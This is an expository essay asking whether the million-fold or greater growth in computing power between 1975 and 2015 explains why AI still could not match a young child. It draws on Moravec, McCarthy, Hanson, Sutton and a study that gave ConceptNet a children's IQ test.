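# Computing power and the abilities of a child, 1975 to 2015: why faster hardware did not bring matching growth in human-like intelligence

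## Forty years of faster computers and children who stayed much the same

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do with their minds. Researchers have long argued about how far success depends on the speed of the machines, and the forty years from 1975 to 2015 make a good test case. Over that time computing power, the number of elementary operations a machine performs per second, grew at least a million-fold by most measures. Children went on learning to talk, recognise faces and stack blocks much as they always had. Although this standard hardly changed, no machine in 2015 could do what an ordinary three-year-old does.

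The standard here is human-like cognitive ability, meaning the range of abilities an ordinary child shows in seeing, speaking, handling objects, understanding people and learning. The breadth of that range matters more than skill at any one task. In 2015 a chess program could beat any child or grandmaster, but it could not find a cup in a cupboard or notice that its opponent was upset.

The contrast between a millionfold growth in computing power and unchanged children is only approximate. A millionfold is one of several growth figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and children's test scores did change.

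### What doubled, and how often

Most growth figures start from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components that fitted on one chip. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *The End of Moore's Law*, the graph had only four real data points: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for 1962 to 1965. Moore extended the line ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975, and the forecast held up.

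Moore had co-founded Intel by the time he returned to the trend in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He traced much of the gain to finer lines, which narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres in 1975. He also lowered his forecast, expecting the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, in a passage reprinted by WikiChip, an online reference work on chips. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives this version as Moore's law.

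Few technologies can shrink this way. A half-gallon container will not hold a gallon of milk, and a battery half the size stores less energy. A digital circuit can shrink because it only has to tell yes from no. Brooks compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The answer is still clear after half the sand is removed, so the pile can be halved again. Because a chip is flat, making each part 1,000 times narrower and 1,000 times shorter lets a million times as many fit in the same area.

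If the number of transistors (the switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles every two years, it doubles 20 times in forty years, which multiplies it by 1,048,576. Real processors grew a little more slowly. Brooks gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and 5 to 10 billion for the processors of early 2017, which is one doubling every 2.1 to 2.2 years. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origin of Moore's law, puts nearly 5 million transistors on an Intel Pentium in 1995, which fits that rate almost exactly. At this pace the transistor count grows roughly 300,000 to 600,000 times in forty years, so a million is only a round number. Part of the gain came from larger chips, which went from 12 square millimetres of silicon in 1971 to a few hundred by 2017.

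Speed grew faster than the number of parts, because smaller transistors also switch more quickly. David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, put the doubling time for speed at eighteen months, and people later attributed the figure to Moore. Moore insisted that he had never said it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019), though even the economist William Nordhaus (2007) credits him with it in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. The figure does describe computers well. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009. If that pace is extended to 2015, capacity doubles 26.7 times in forty years and grows by a factor of about 107 million, roughly a hundred times the growth that a 24-month doubling time would give.

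The last decade of that sum is less certain than the rest. A processor works in time with an internal clock, and clock speeds rose from about 5 million ticks per second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. Soon afterwards they levelled off at around 3.5 billion because faster chips ran too hot, so chip makers began to put several processors on one chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, built an index from the industry's standard speed tests, which mostly cover servers. They found that after about 2005 the time to finish a single task improved more slowly, while the number of tasks finished in a given time kept growing at about the old rate until 2015. The hundred million therefore applies to a machine with plenty of work it can do in parallel, and a program whose steps have to follow one another gained a good deal less.

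Price matters as much as speed to a laboratory with a budget, and Nordhaus measured both. His unit of computing power is that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two of them in eighty. He worked out what a given amount of calculation cost on each machine, including capital and running costs, in 2006 dollars. No single speed test covers so long a period, so he linked several into one index, and errors can build up across the links. As a check, his colleague Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The index gave 410 billion, which is very close after so many links.

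Nordhaus's yearly rates imply that the cost of a computation fell about 6.4 million-fold between 1975 and 2005. For ordinary processors, Coyle and Hampton find an average fall of 9 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. They measure this in base-ten logarithms, so costs fell about eight-fold over the decade, rather than the two-and-a-half-fold that an ordinary 9 per cent a year would give. Multiplying the two falls gives roughly fifty million-fold over the forty years, though this figure is loose because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. Graphics processors, which do many simple sums at once and later became the main hardware for AI, got cheaper even faster, by about nineteen-fold between 2006 and 2015.

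Much of the saving went into cheaper machines, and the typical computer sped up by far less than a million times. The median machine in Nordhaus's data for 2000 to 2006 had about 11,000 times the power of the median machine of the 1970s and cost hundreds of times less to run. Median power only doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s, to 150 million units. That is the power of the VAX-11/780, the standard for 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), and computers in AI laboratories stayed near that level until about 1990.

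The speed of the fastest supercomputers rose by about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1965 and 2015, doubling roughly every 1.3 years. At that rate, speed increases two to four billion times in forty years. Comparing individual machines gives a smaller increase. The Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of about 160 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second). Tianhe-2, the fastest computer of 2015, had a peak of about 55 million billion, some 340 million times as much. Nordhaus adds that builders probably tuned such machines to the speed test, and that the machines are less versatile than a personal computer.

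| What one counts | Doubling time | Gain, 1975 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, by Moore's 1975 rule | 2 years | about 1 million |
| Operations per second, personal computers | 1.5 years | about 100 million |
| Operations per dollar | about 1.6 years | about 50 million |
| Peak speed of the fastest machines | 1.3 to 1.4 years | several hundred million to a few billion |

"At least a million-fold" is a fair summary of the change in chips, prices and record-setting machines, but it overstates the change in the computer on a typical desk or in a typical machine room.

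### How steady the children were

The average IQ score stays at 100 because publishers reset it with each new edition of a test, using the results of a large sample of people. Without that adjustment, scores have risen slowly over the last century, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in passing in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Psychologists call this the Flynn effect. The most often quoted rate is about three points a decade, which would make about twelve points between 1975 and 2015. The standard deviation of an IQ test is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. On that scale, twelve points is a real change that would matter a great deal to a school.

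The scoring tables of the WPPSI-III, a widely used IQ test for children from four to a little over seven, offer a rough way to convert IQ points into years of growing up. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) scored one set of answers as if children of different ages had given them. The answers earned a verbal IQ of 100 for a four-year-old, 88 for a five-year-old and 72 for a seven-year-old, so twelve points are worth about one year between ages four and five. If young children's IQ scores rose at the usual rate, about twelve points over forty years, a four-year-old in 2015 would have done about as well on such questions as a five-year-old in 1975.

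Other abilities seem to have moved differently. The number of digits people can repeat back after one hearing appears to have stayed level for decades, and on at least one British test of how schoolchildren reason about volume and weight, scores fell between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. So it would be wrong to picture a general rise in which every ability took part. The exact rate hardly matters for the puzzle anyway. Suppose the Flynn effect were twice as strong as people usually say: the drift would then be two years of a child's development, over a period in which computing got tens of millions of times cheaper. (An IQ point and an operation per second are different kinds of unit, so one cannot set the two growth rates side by side as if they were speeds on the same road.)

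Children's test scores changed over this period, but their brains did not change in any way that matters here. Forty years is less than two human generations, which is much too short for the brain to evolve much. Schooling, health or practice with tests may have raised the scores, but whatever the cause, it acted on the same kind of brain. It is fair to call the children "stable" if that means their brains stayed the same while their test scores drifted by a year or so. Nothing in that drift suggests that the three-year-olds of 1975 lacked any of the abilities listed above.

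### What programs could do in 1975 and in 2015

By 1975, programs could already do some things that look hard. They played passable chess, and one could follow typed orders about a simulated table of toy blocks. Ohlsson and colleagues report that a 1960s program by T. G. Evans solved picture analogies from an IQ test, with scores ranging from just below the median for American 9th graders to just above the median for 12th graders. By 2015, programs could do far more. Walsh credits deep learning, in which networks of many layers learn from examples, with dramatic advances in recognising speech and images and in handling language. Brooks thought speech recognition had become good enough to make talking assistants in phones and living rooms useful. One 2015 program did at least as well as 200 people recruited online on multiple-choice verbal questions like those in IQ tests. But John McCarthy,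 one of the founders of AI, had complained in the late 1950s that no program could carry out verbal reasoning so simple that nearly anyone can do it, and this was still true in 2015. Ohlsson and colleagues give three questions that an average eight-year-old can answer and that, as far as they knew, no system could answer reliably: why people wear sunscreen in summer, why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, and what to do on seeing a strange grown-up lying in the street.

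### The ConceptNet test

Comparisons between programs and children are usually informal. In 2008, for example, Brooks named the language of a four-year-old as a goal for AI but did not specify a test for it. Ohlsson and colleagues wanted a measurement, so they gave a computer program the questions from the verbal half of the WPPSI-III. The fixed set of answers in the age comparison above came from that program.

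The program was ConceptNet 4, a store of everyday knowledge that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had collected from volunteers on the web. Each statement in it links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer" or "a car has a steering wheel". A companion program, AnalogySpace, arranges the better-supported statements, covering about 22,000 concepts, in a table with a row for each concept and a column for each possible feature. It then compresses the table by keeping only the 500 strongest patterns. This places concepts with many shared features close together, which lets the program guess at facts that no volunteer entered.

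ConceptNet cannot take an IQ test on its own. The researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn each question into a list of concepts, look up the features that matched best, and discard answers of the wrong kind. For "where" questions, they kept only relations about location. For "what colour" questions, they wrote a special routine because the program had been answering "blue" to nearly everything, even for snow. They practised on their own questions and finalised their method before running the real ones. The real questions are trade secrets, so all the examples in the paper are invented. Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers using the test's official guide, since only a licensed clinical psychologist or a university researcher in psychology may do so.

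The test has five verbal parts, each with an average score of 10 for a child's age and a standard deviation of 3. ConceptNet scored as follows when compared with children aged exactly four.

| Part | Invented example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both … | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it; it is square and you can open it | 7 |
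| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

A verbal IQ uses three of the five parts. The program scored 100 on the standard three, which is average for a four-year-old. Examiners have some freedom in choosing the three, and the program's rank among four-year-olds ranged from the 21st percentile with the worst three to the 79th with the best. Compared with seven-year-olds, it fell below the 10th percentile whichever three were used.

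The scores on the separate parts of the test are more informative than the total. ConceptNet did well where the answer was a stored fact or an overlap between two sets of stored facts. It did badly on the two parts closest to what people mean by common sense, which require building an explanation or putting several clues together. On Comprehension it scored 2 points in total. Asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, it answered that sunscreen is used for "box". In one version of the method, its best answer about shaking hands was an epileptic fit. Asked what a saw is for, it replied that an eye is used to see, having taken "saw" for the past tense of "see". For Word Reasoning, the researchers tried three clues of their own that pointed to a lion: the male has a mane, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. The program's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and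 cat. A four-year-old might well say "tiger" but seems very unlikely to say "farm" after three clues about an animal.

The good scores were also less stable than a child's knowledge, which does not change much when the child learns a few more words. Between two releases of the database, the second with about 5 per cent more concepts, the score for Similarities dropped from 19, the highest the scale allows, to 13.

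The researchers rightly warn against concluding that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. A children's IQ test is designed for a child who can already hear the question, understand the sentence, and know that the adult wants an answer. For ConceptNet, people supplied those abilities in code. The test also samples only a few abilities, which in a child go along with many others but which a program can have without the rest. The result does not mark the limit of what was possible in 2015, because ConceptNet was only one system, tested by people who had not built it, and the researchers thought better language tools and purpose-built reasoning routines would raise its score. The result does show one gap fairly precisely, which is that the program could define words at least as well as a four-year-old but could hardly explain anything.

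There are three main explanations for why forty years of faster hardware left these gaps. The first is that the machines were still too weak, and that enough additional computing power would bring the missing abilities. The second is that the machines were fast enough, or nearly so, but nobody had the right algorithm, the step-by-step method for identifying a lion from three clues. The third is that a child learns differently, by handling things, trying them out and living among people who talk to her, and neither a faster processor nor a larger store of typed-in facts provides that experience.

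## The case that computing power sets the pace

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that weak computers were holding AI back. As a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford, he worked on programs that judged distance from pairs of camera images. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even this basic part of vision. But McCarthy thought the computers were good enough and that the field lacked theory.

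### How far short the machines fell

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec tried to quantify the shortfall. He started with vision because biologists had worked out what some nerve cells near the retina do. Each group of cells performs a simple operation on its own small patch of the image, such as detecting an edge or a movement. A computer can do something similar to a whole picture, for example by subtracting from each point the average brightness of the points around it, which removes smooth shading and leaves sharp detail. Moravec called this a simple operator and asked how many of them the human visual system performs per second.

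The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending a picture of a million points. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one operation, so he supposed that each picture goes through a thousand operations in turn. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 simple operations on million-point pictures every second.

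Moravec compared this with the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories in the 1970s. It needed at least 10 seconds to apply one carefully written operator to a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million points, so a million-point picture would take 160 seconds. A person's visual system applies 1.6 million operators in that time, so the PDP-10 was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. A program need not apply every operator to every part of every picture, so he divided this figure by ten and rounded the answer down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

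The weakest step is the one from thickness to a thousand operations, because it assumes that the deeper layers compute as much as the retina does, which nobody had measured. The factor of ten is also a guess. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, a laboratory would still have needed a thousand PDP-10s to match human vision. And the 10 seconds was for hand-written machine code. Moravec reckoned that the same operator in interpreted Lisp, which AI researchers liked because it was easy to write, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

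He also estimated the power of the whole brain in a different way, by how many different states a device can reach in a given time. He counted this in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of states. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10 could carry out one of 32 instructions on one of 16 registers and one of about 262,000 memory locations in each millionth of a second. That choice is worth 27 bits, which gives at most 27 million bits per second. This makes the brain about 1.5 million times as powerful, which Moravec gave as a million. After his allowance of ten, seeing would take up about a tenth of the brain, so the two estimates fit together reasonably well. The measure is strange, though, because it counts unpredictable changes whether or not they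 do anything useful, so a television showing static would score well.

Moravec expected the gap to close within about ten years. In 1976 the parts for a machine a little weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought the new market for cheap processors would speed this up to a thousandfold fall over the next ten. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such machines. Prices fell far more slowly than he forecast. By his later figures, a machine as fast as a PDP-10 still cost $1,000 in 1990, although by then that price bought a complete personal computer. The missed date does not undermine the claim that the machines were too weak, because the slower fall in prices only meant that they stayed too weak for longer.

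### Why more power might have been enough

Moravec used an analogy with flight to answer the objection that faster machines are useless to someone who has no idea what to run on them. Birds, bats and insects had always shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled when their engines were too weak for their weight. With a strong enough engine, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Engineers learned most of their aerodynamics after they had bad aeroplanes to experiment with, and within a few decades they had far outdone the birds. He thought AI researchers in 1976 lacked the computing power they needed, and were like inventors trying to design the perfect wing on paper because they had no engine.

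Moravec also argued from biology. Intelligent animals have evolved more than once, from ancestors that had hardly any brain. The octopus belongs to the same branch of the animal kingdom as shellfish, and Moravec describes a film in which one works out how to pull the cork from a glass bowl containing a lobster. Birds do their cleverest learning with parts of the brain that mammals do not have. If evolution found several workable designs by blind trial and error, such designs cannot be very rare, and engineers with enough computing power should be able to find one too.

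Moravec's boldest claim was that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that machines were too slow to run them. A brute-force solution tries a vast number of possibilities instead of working out which one is right. He did not list these solutions. The claim is clearly true of chess, where the rules define every legal move and determine who has won. It is much harder to see what a brute-force solution would be for a question like why people shake hands, which ConceptNet failed to answer in 2015. Nobody had a list of all possible explanations or a rule for recognising the right one, and a faster processor does not provide them.

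A more modest version of the argument does not need the solutions to be known in advance. With more power, researchers could try out competing schemes instead of arguing about them, and the results would suggest better ones. Programs that helped to write other programs would speed this up further. Ideas would still matter, but researchers would get them by experiment, and computing power would limit how many experiments they could do. Moravec blamed the field's reluctance to work this way on a kind of snobbery. He thought its leading figures wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, with the laws of intelligence found first and the machines built afterwards. He doubted that rocket builders would have got far by looking for universal laws of rocket construction before building a rocket.

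### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1976 paper, Moravec wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results were "embarrassingly sparse". This was awkward for his view that computing power sets the pace. One possible explanation is that even a very large improvement makes little visible difference if the machines are still a million times too slow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) went through the machines AI researchers had used and offered another explanation, that most of the improvement did not reach those researchers in the form of faster machines.

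| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about a million dollars | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The price of the computers used in AI research fell more than a thousandfold while their speed hardly changed. In the late 1950s AI researchers used the largest computers available. Disappointing results then shrank their budgets, and the number of research groups grew. Whenever computing got cheaper, laboratories bought cheaper machines or more of them. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, contrasts this with the weapons laboratories, which kept buying new supercomputers. Prices settled and speed began to climb only after 1990.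 By his figures, an AI or robotics program typically had 30 MIPS of computing power in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998, which means it doubled a little more than once a year.

Nordhaus's data support the flat stretch, since his median machine of the 1980s was only as fast as a VAX. But the computing power available to each researcher still grew, because fewer researchers had to share a machine. Moravec estimated in 1976 that each user of a shared PDP-10 got about a tenth of it. A researcher with her own Sun-3 in 1985 therefore had roughly ten times the computing power of a researcher in 1975, even though both used a 1-MIPS machine.

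Moravec argues that few people in the field complained about their computers because the machines looked much more powerful than they were. Everyone compared them with people doing arithmetic, which people do very badly. A person uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, while a computer does sums with as few circuits as possible. Moravec estimates that if those neurons could be rewired as arithmetic circuits, a person would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Researchers who worked on reasoning and games saw programs do about as well as human beginners and thought the machines adequate. In robotics, the same machines could barely hold one camera image in memory, and serious analysis of it took hours.

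If Moravec is right, 1975 to 2015 is a misleading period to judge by, because for the first fifteen years AI laboratories mostly used the growth in computing to buy cheaper machines, not faster ones. But their machines did get faster over the next twenty-five years, and by his own figures the first eight brought a 500-fold gain. The earlier plateau in speed can't explain why human-like intelligence didn't grow to match in those years. Moravec also has to argue that the machines started so far behind that even this growth left them short, which depends on how much computing a brain does.

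### What improved in the 1990s

Moravec's best evidence is the list of things that began to work once computers got faster. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels steered by a large computer, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. A 1-MIPS machine could do little more than follow a white line. With 10 MIPS, early self-driving vans could follow patches of grey, and with about 100 MIPS, Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles made long trips on real roads.

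Programs that read printed text became good at the end of the 1980s, when 10-MIPS machines were common, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II recognized speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words, on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. On a 1-MIPS machine the same run would have taken nearly five years, too long for anyone to have tried it.

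The EQP run illustrates Moravec's point that some methods become useful only when computers are fast enough to run them. Another example is the robotics task of finding objects in a cluttered bin. Programs could already do this at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour. At 10,000 MIPS the same method would take under four seconds, fast enough for a robot to use.

Chess is the closest thing to a control group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines because the matches were good publicity, so chess research was never stuck at 1 MIPS. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, examining 200 million positions a second, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while the fields that had been stuck at that speed were only beginning to show results. This is what one would expect if computing power sets the pace.

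Methods changed at the same time as computing power, so the record cannot show how much each contributed. Moravec himself says that at 1 MIPS the best programs were carefully crafted by hand, while at 100 MIPS programs that learned from data did better. Sphinx II learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings, which researchers collected from thousands of volunteers in exchange for pizza and ice cream. Moravec could fairly reply that nobody could have run such a learning program on a PDP-10. That would make the extra power necessary for the advance but not sufficient, since someone still had to write the program and collect the recordings.

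### Hanson's objections

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also published comments on it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest could greatly speed up AI. If it was the fastest computer that any AI researcher could use, then Moravec had to show that nobody had a fast one before 1990. Hanson believed that some had used the Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of small processors.

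Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer and that the Connection Machine was less useful than it looked. On a sabbatical in 1992, he had tried to run his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors were slow to pass data to one another, and in half a dozen attempts he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation. As for firing people, he calculated that giving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the remaining 1 per cent would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred. At one doubling a year, that equals about seven years of hardware growth, but he thought the political fallout would cut the field's funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that those who remained would still be ahead, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the people is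 ten times as much each.

Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. He assumed that full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, a million times the workstation's starting speed, or about twenty doublings.

| Researchers kept | Computing for each | Year of full AI |
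|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | the baseline | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times the baseline | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

Getting rid of 99 per cent of the researchers brings the date forward by only six years, because computing power rises in proportion to spending but grows exponentially over time. Moravec slightly understates the benefit, since he gives the ten remaining researchers the computer budget of those who left but not their salaries. Adding the salaries would give them nearly 200 times the baseline and save about one more year. He did not believe the bottom row anyway, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years. Many advances depend on luck, he argued, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

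This is a large concession, because the model now has two inputs, machines and people's attempts. Hanson observed that it leaves out how many attempts AI needs and how the number of researchers affects them. Without those figures, nobody can tell which input is limiting progress. He added that if a large crowd of researchers could work as efficiently as a small one, it would make sense to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. By this point, Moravec held that computing was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got a vast machine.

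Hanson's other objection was to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to need fast machines. They had gone instead into areas where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. The improvement of the fields on Moravec's list with faster machines is therefore unsurprising, and gives no reason to expect the same elsewhere. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs both huge speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would bring in that knowledge at the same pace. Moravec did not really answer, but he said that bigger systems would need far more experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, which is close to agreeing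 that knowledge might not keep pace.

Another commentator, the physicist Włodzisław Duch, mentioned the "fifth generation" computer project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but achieved little. He regarded speed as one of several necessary conditions. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that AI's computers fell short by a factor of up to a hundred million. His reply is a good argument against the view that size hardly matters, which Duch had not expressed.

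### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known later statement of the case for computing power. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped invent reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He claimed that seventy years of AI research showed that general methods that use more and more computing are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

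Sutton's explanation depends on how long a research project lasts. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows fourfold in three years and about a thousandfold in fifteen. Over three years, a researcher does better by building in what people know about the problem, because computers will not change much in that time. But over fifteen years, that knowledge makes the program complicated and hard to scale up, and a simpler program that can use a thousand times more computing power overtakes it. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers like programs that think the way they believe their own minds do.

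He gives four examples. Most chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, first in a competition in the 1970s and more decisively later. In vision, networks that learn from examples replaced programs that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by people. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they are given.

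Moravec thought that most of the methods were already there, whereas Sutton says that most methods people try are the wrong kind and that extra computing is wasted on them. ConceptNet, with its store of facts typed in by volunteers, looks very much like the kind he expects to lose out, and a faster machine would not have changed that. So *The Bitter Lesson* is partly an argument about algorithms. It suggests that in the years before 2015 laboratories were short of computing power and spent much of what they had on programs that could not use more of it.

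Hanson's complaint about the choice of examples also applies here, because three of Sutton's four cases were already on Moravec's list and the fourth is another board game. In games the rules determine whether a program has won, and in speech and vision there are large collections of examples labeled with the right answers. It is less clear what a program would search through, or what would count as success, in comforting an upset friend.

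Many people have since taken language models, programs trained to predict text, as strong confirmation of Sutton's essay, but Sutton does not agree. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he said that language models clearly use massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such a system. Sutton saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but said that in practice researchers who begin with human knowledge have always got stuck with it.

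The computational linguist Anna Rogers, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), goes further and suggests that language models may show the opposite of the lesson, because they depend on the scale of human data and not just computation. Developers increased the text and the computing power together, so the models' success does not by itself show how much each contributed, and it is hard to credit that success to computing power alone.

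Sutton has also said outright that computing power is not the central ingredient of intelligence, though more of it helps, in IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender acredita que a inteligência*, the Portuguese version of a 2025 interview. In June 2026 he argued that a model which only imitates cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he made an exception for systems whose output is checked, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the programming assistant Claude Code, which he considers capable of true discovery. Many language models now work with tools and tests of this kind, so his criticism covers less of current AI than the headline suggests.

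A month later he started a company, Oak Lab, to build programs that keep learning while they work. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he called today's deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs "fundamentally new ideas". His long-term goal is a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a dim light bulb uses.

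## The case that the programs, not the machines, were missing

Sutton's complaint that AI needs new ideas is old. In May 1976 John McCarthy wrote a page of notes disagreeing with most of his student Moravec's paper about computing power.

### McCarthy's two claims

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on computers a billion times as powerful. That is a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

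The doubt about a billionfold increase in computing power rests on the view that no machine is fast enough to make the wrong program work. This does not imply that an existing computer, such as a PDP-10, would be enough with the right program. Someone could hold that AI needed both new ideas and much faster machines. A success on a giant computer using only the methods of 1976 would have refuted the doubt. But no success on a giant computer could refute the faith in existing computers, because a better programmer might always do the same with less computing power.

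McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted. This fits with his other claims, because people may need a big machine to discover a program that a small one could then run. Moravec recalls having a similar idea, seeing the growing computer as a platform for evolving the algorithms.

McCarthy called the statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false", and he used Moravec's own figures to show how to check it. By those figures, vision takes a thousand operations on each picture, and each operation takes 160 seconds on a million-point picture. The total is less than two days on a PDP-10, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. Anyone with a brute-force solution to vision could therefore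 have run it overnight on one photograph to show that it worked, but nobody did. Moravec's best reply would be that finding the right thousand operations takes many attempts, and at nine hours each, a researcher with a KL-10 to herself gets fewer than a thousand attempts a year.

McCarthy kept his opinion for the rest of his career. Moravec remembers him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" rather than better computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. He borrowed the psychologist Arthur Jensen's suggestion that all normal people have the same mental mechanisms and differ mainly in things like speed and memory. McCarthy thought that computers, by contrast, have plenty of speed and memory but only the mechanisms that programmers understand well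 enough to write down, so a program may have some abilities of a teenager and still lack some of a two-year-old's.

He concluded from this that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was Deep Blue. Good players mentally divide a position into parts and consider how the parts affect one another, and he thought chess programs made up for lacking this skill by doing up to many millions of times as much computation. He compared work on computer chess to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying them.

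If heavy computation always proves a lack of understanding, as the rule says, then no result can count as evidence that a task needs heavy computation. The rule also assumes that a grandmaster computes very little, which is true only of the moves she consciously considers. Nobody has measured how much her billions of neurons compute in the meantime. In 2007 McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on the same missing skill of dividing up the board. The programs that later beat the best players did need new ideas, but not the ones he had expected. They combined search with learning, and nobody had to write the skill of dividing up the board in by hand.

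### What speed does for a program

A faster machine running the same program gives the same answers sooner. ConceptNet's answer to three clues about a lion was "farm", and a computer a thousand times as fast would have produced the same answer in a thousandth of the time. Walsh, adapting an argument from the writer Vernor Vinge, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He was arguing only against runaway growth in machine intelligence, and in 2016 he expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years.

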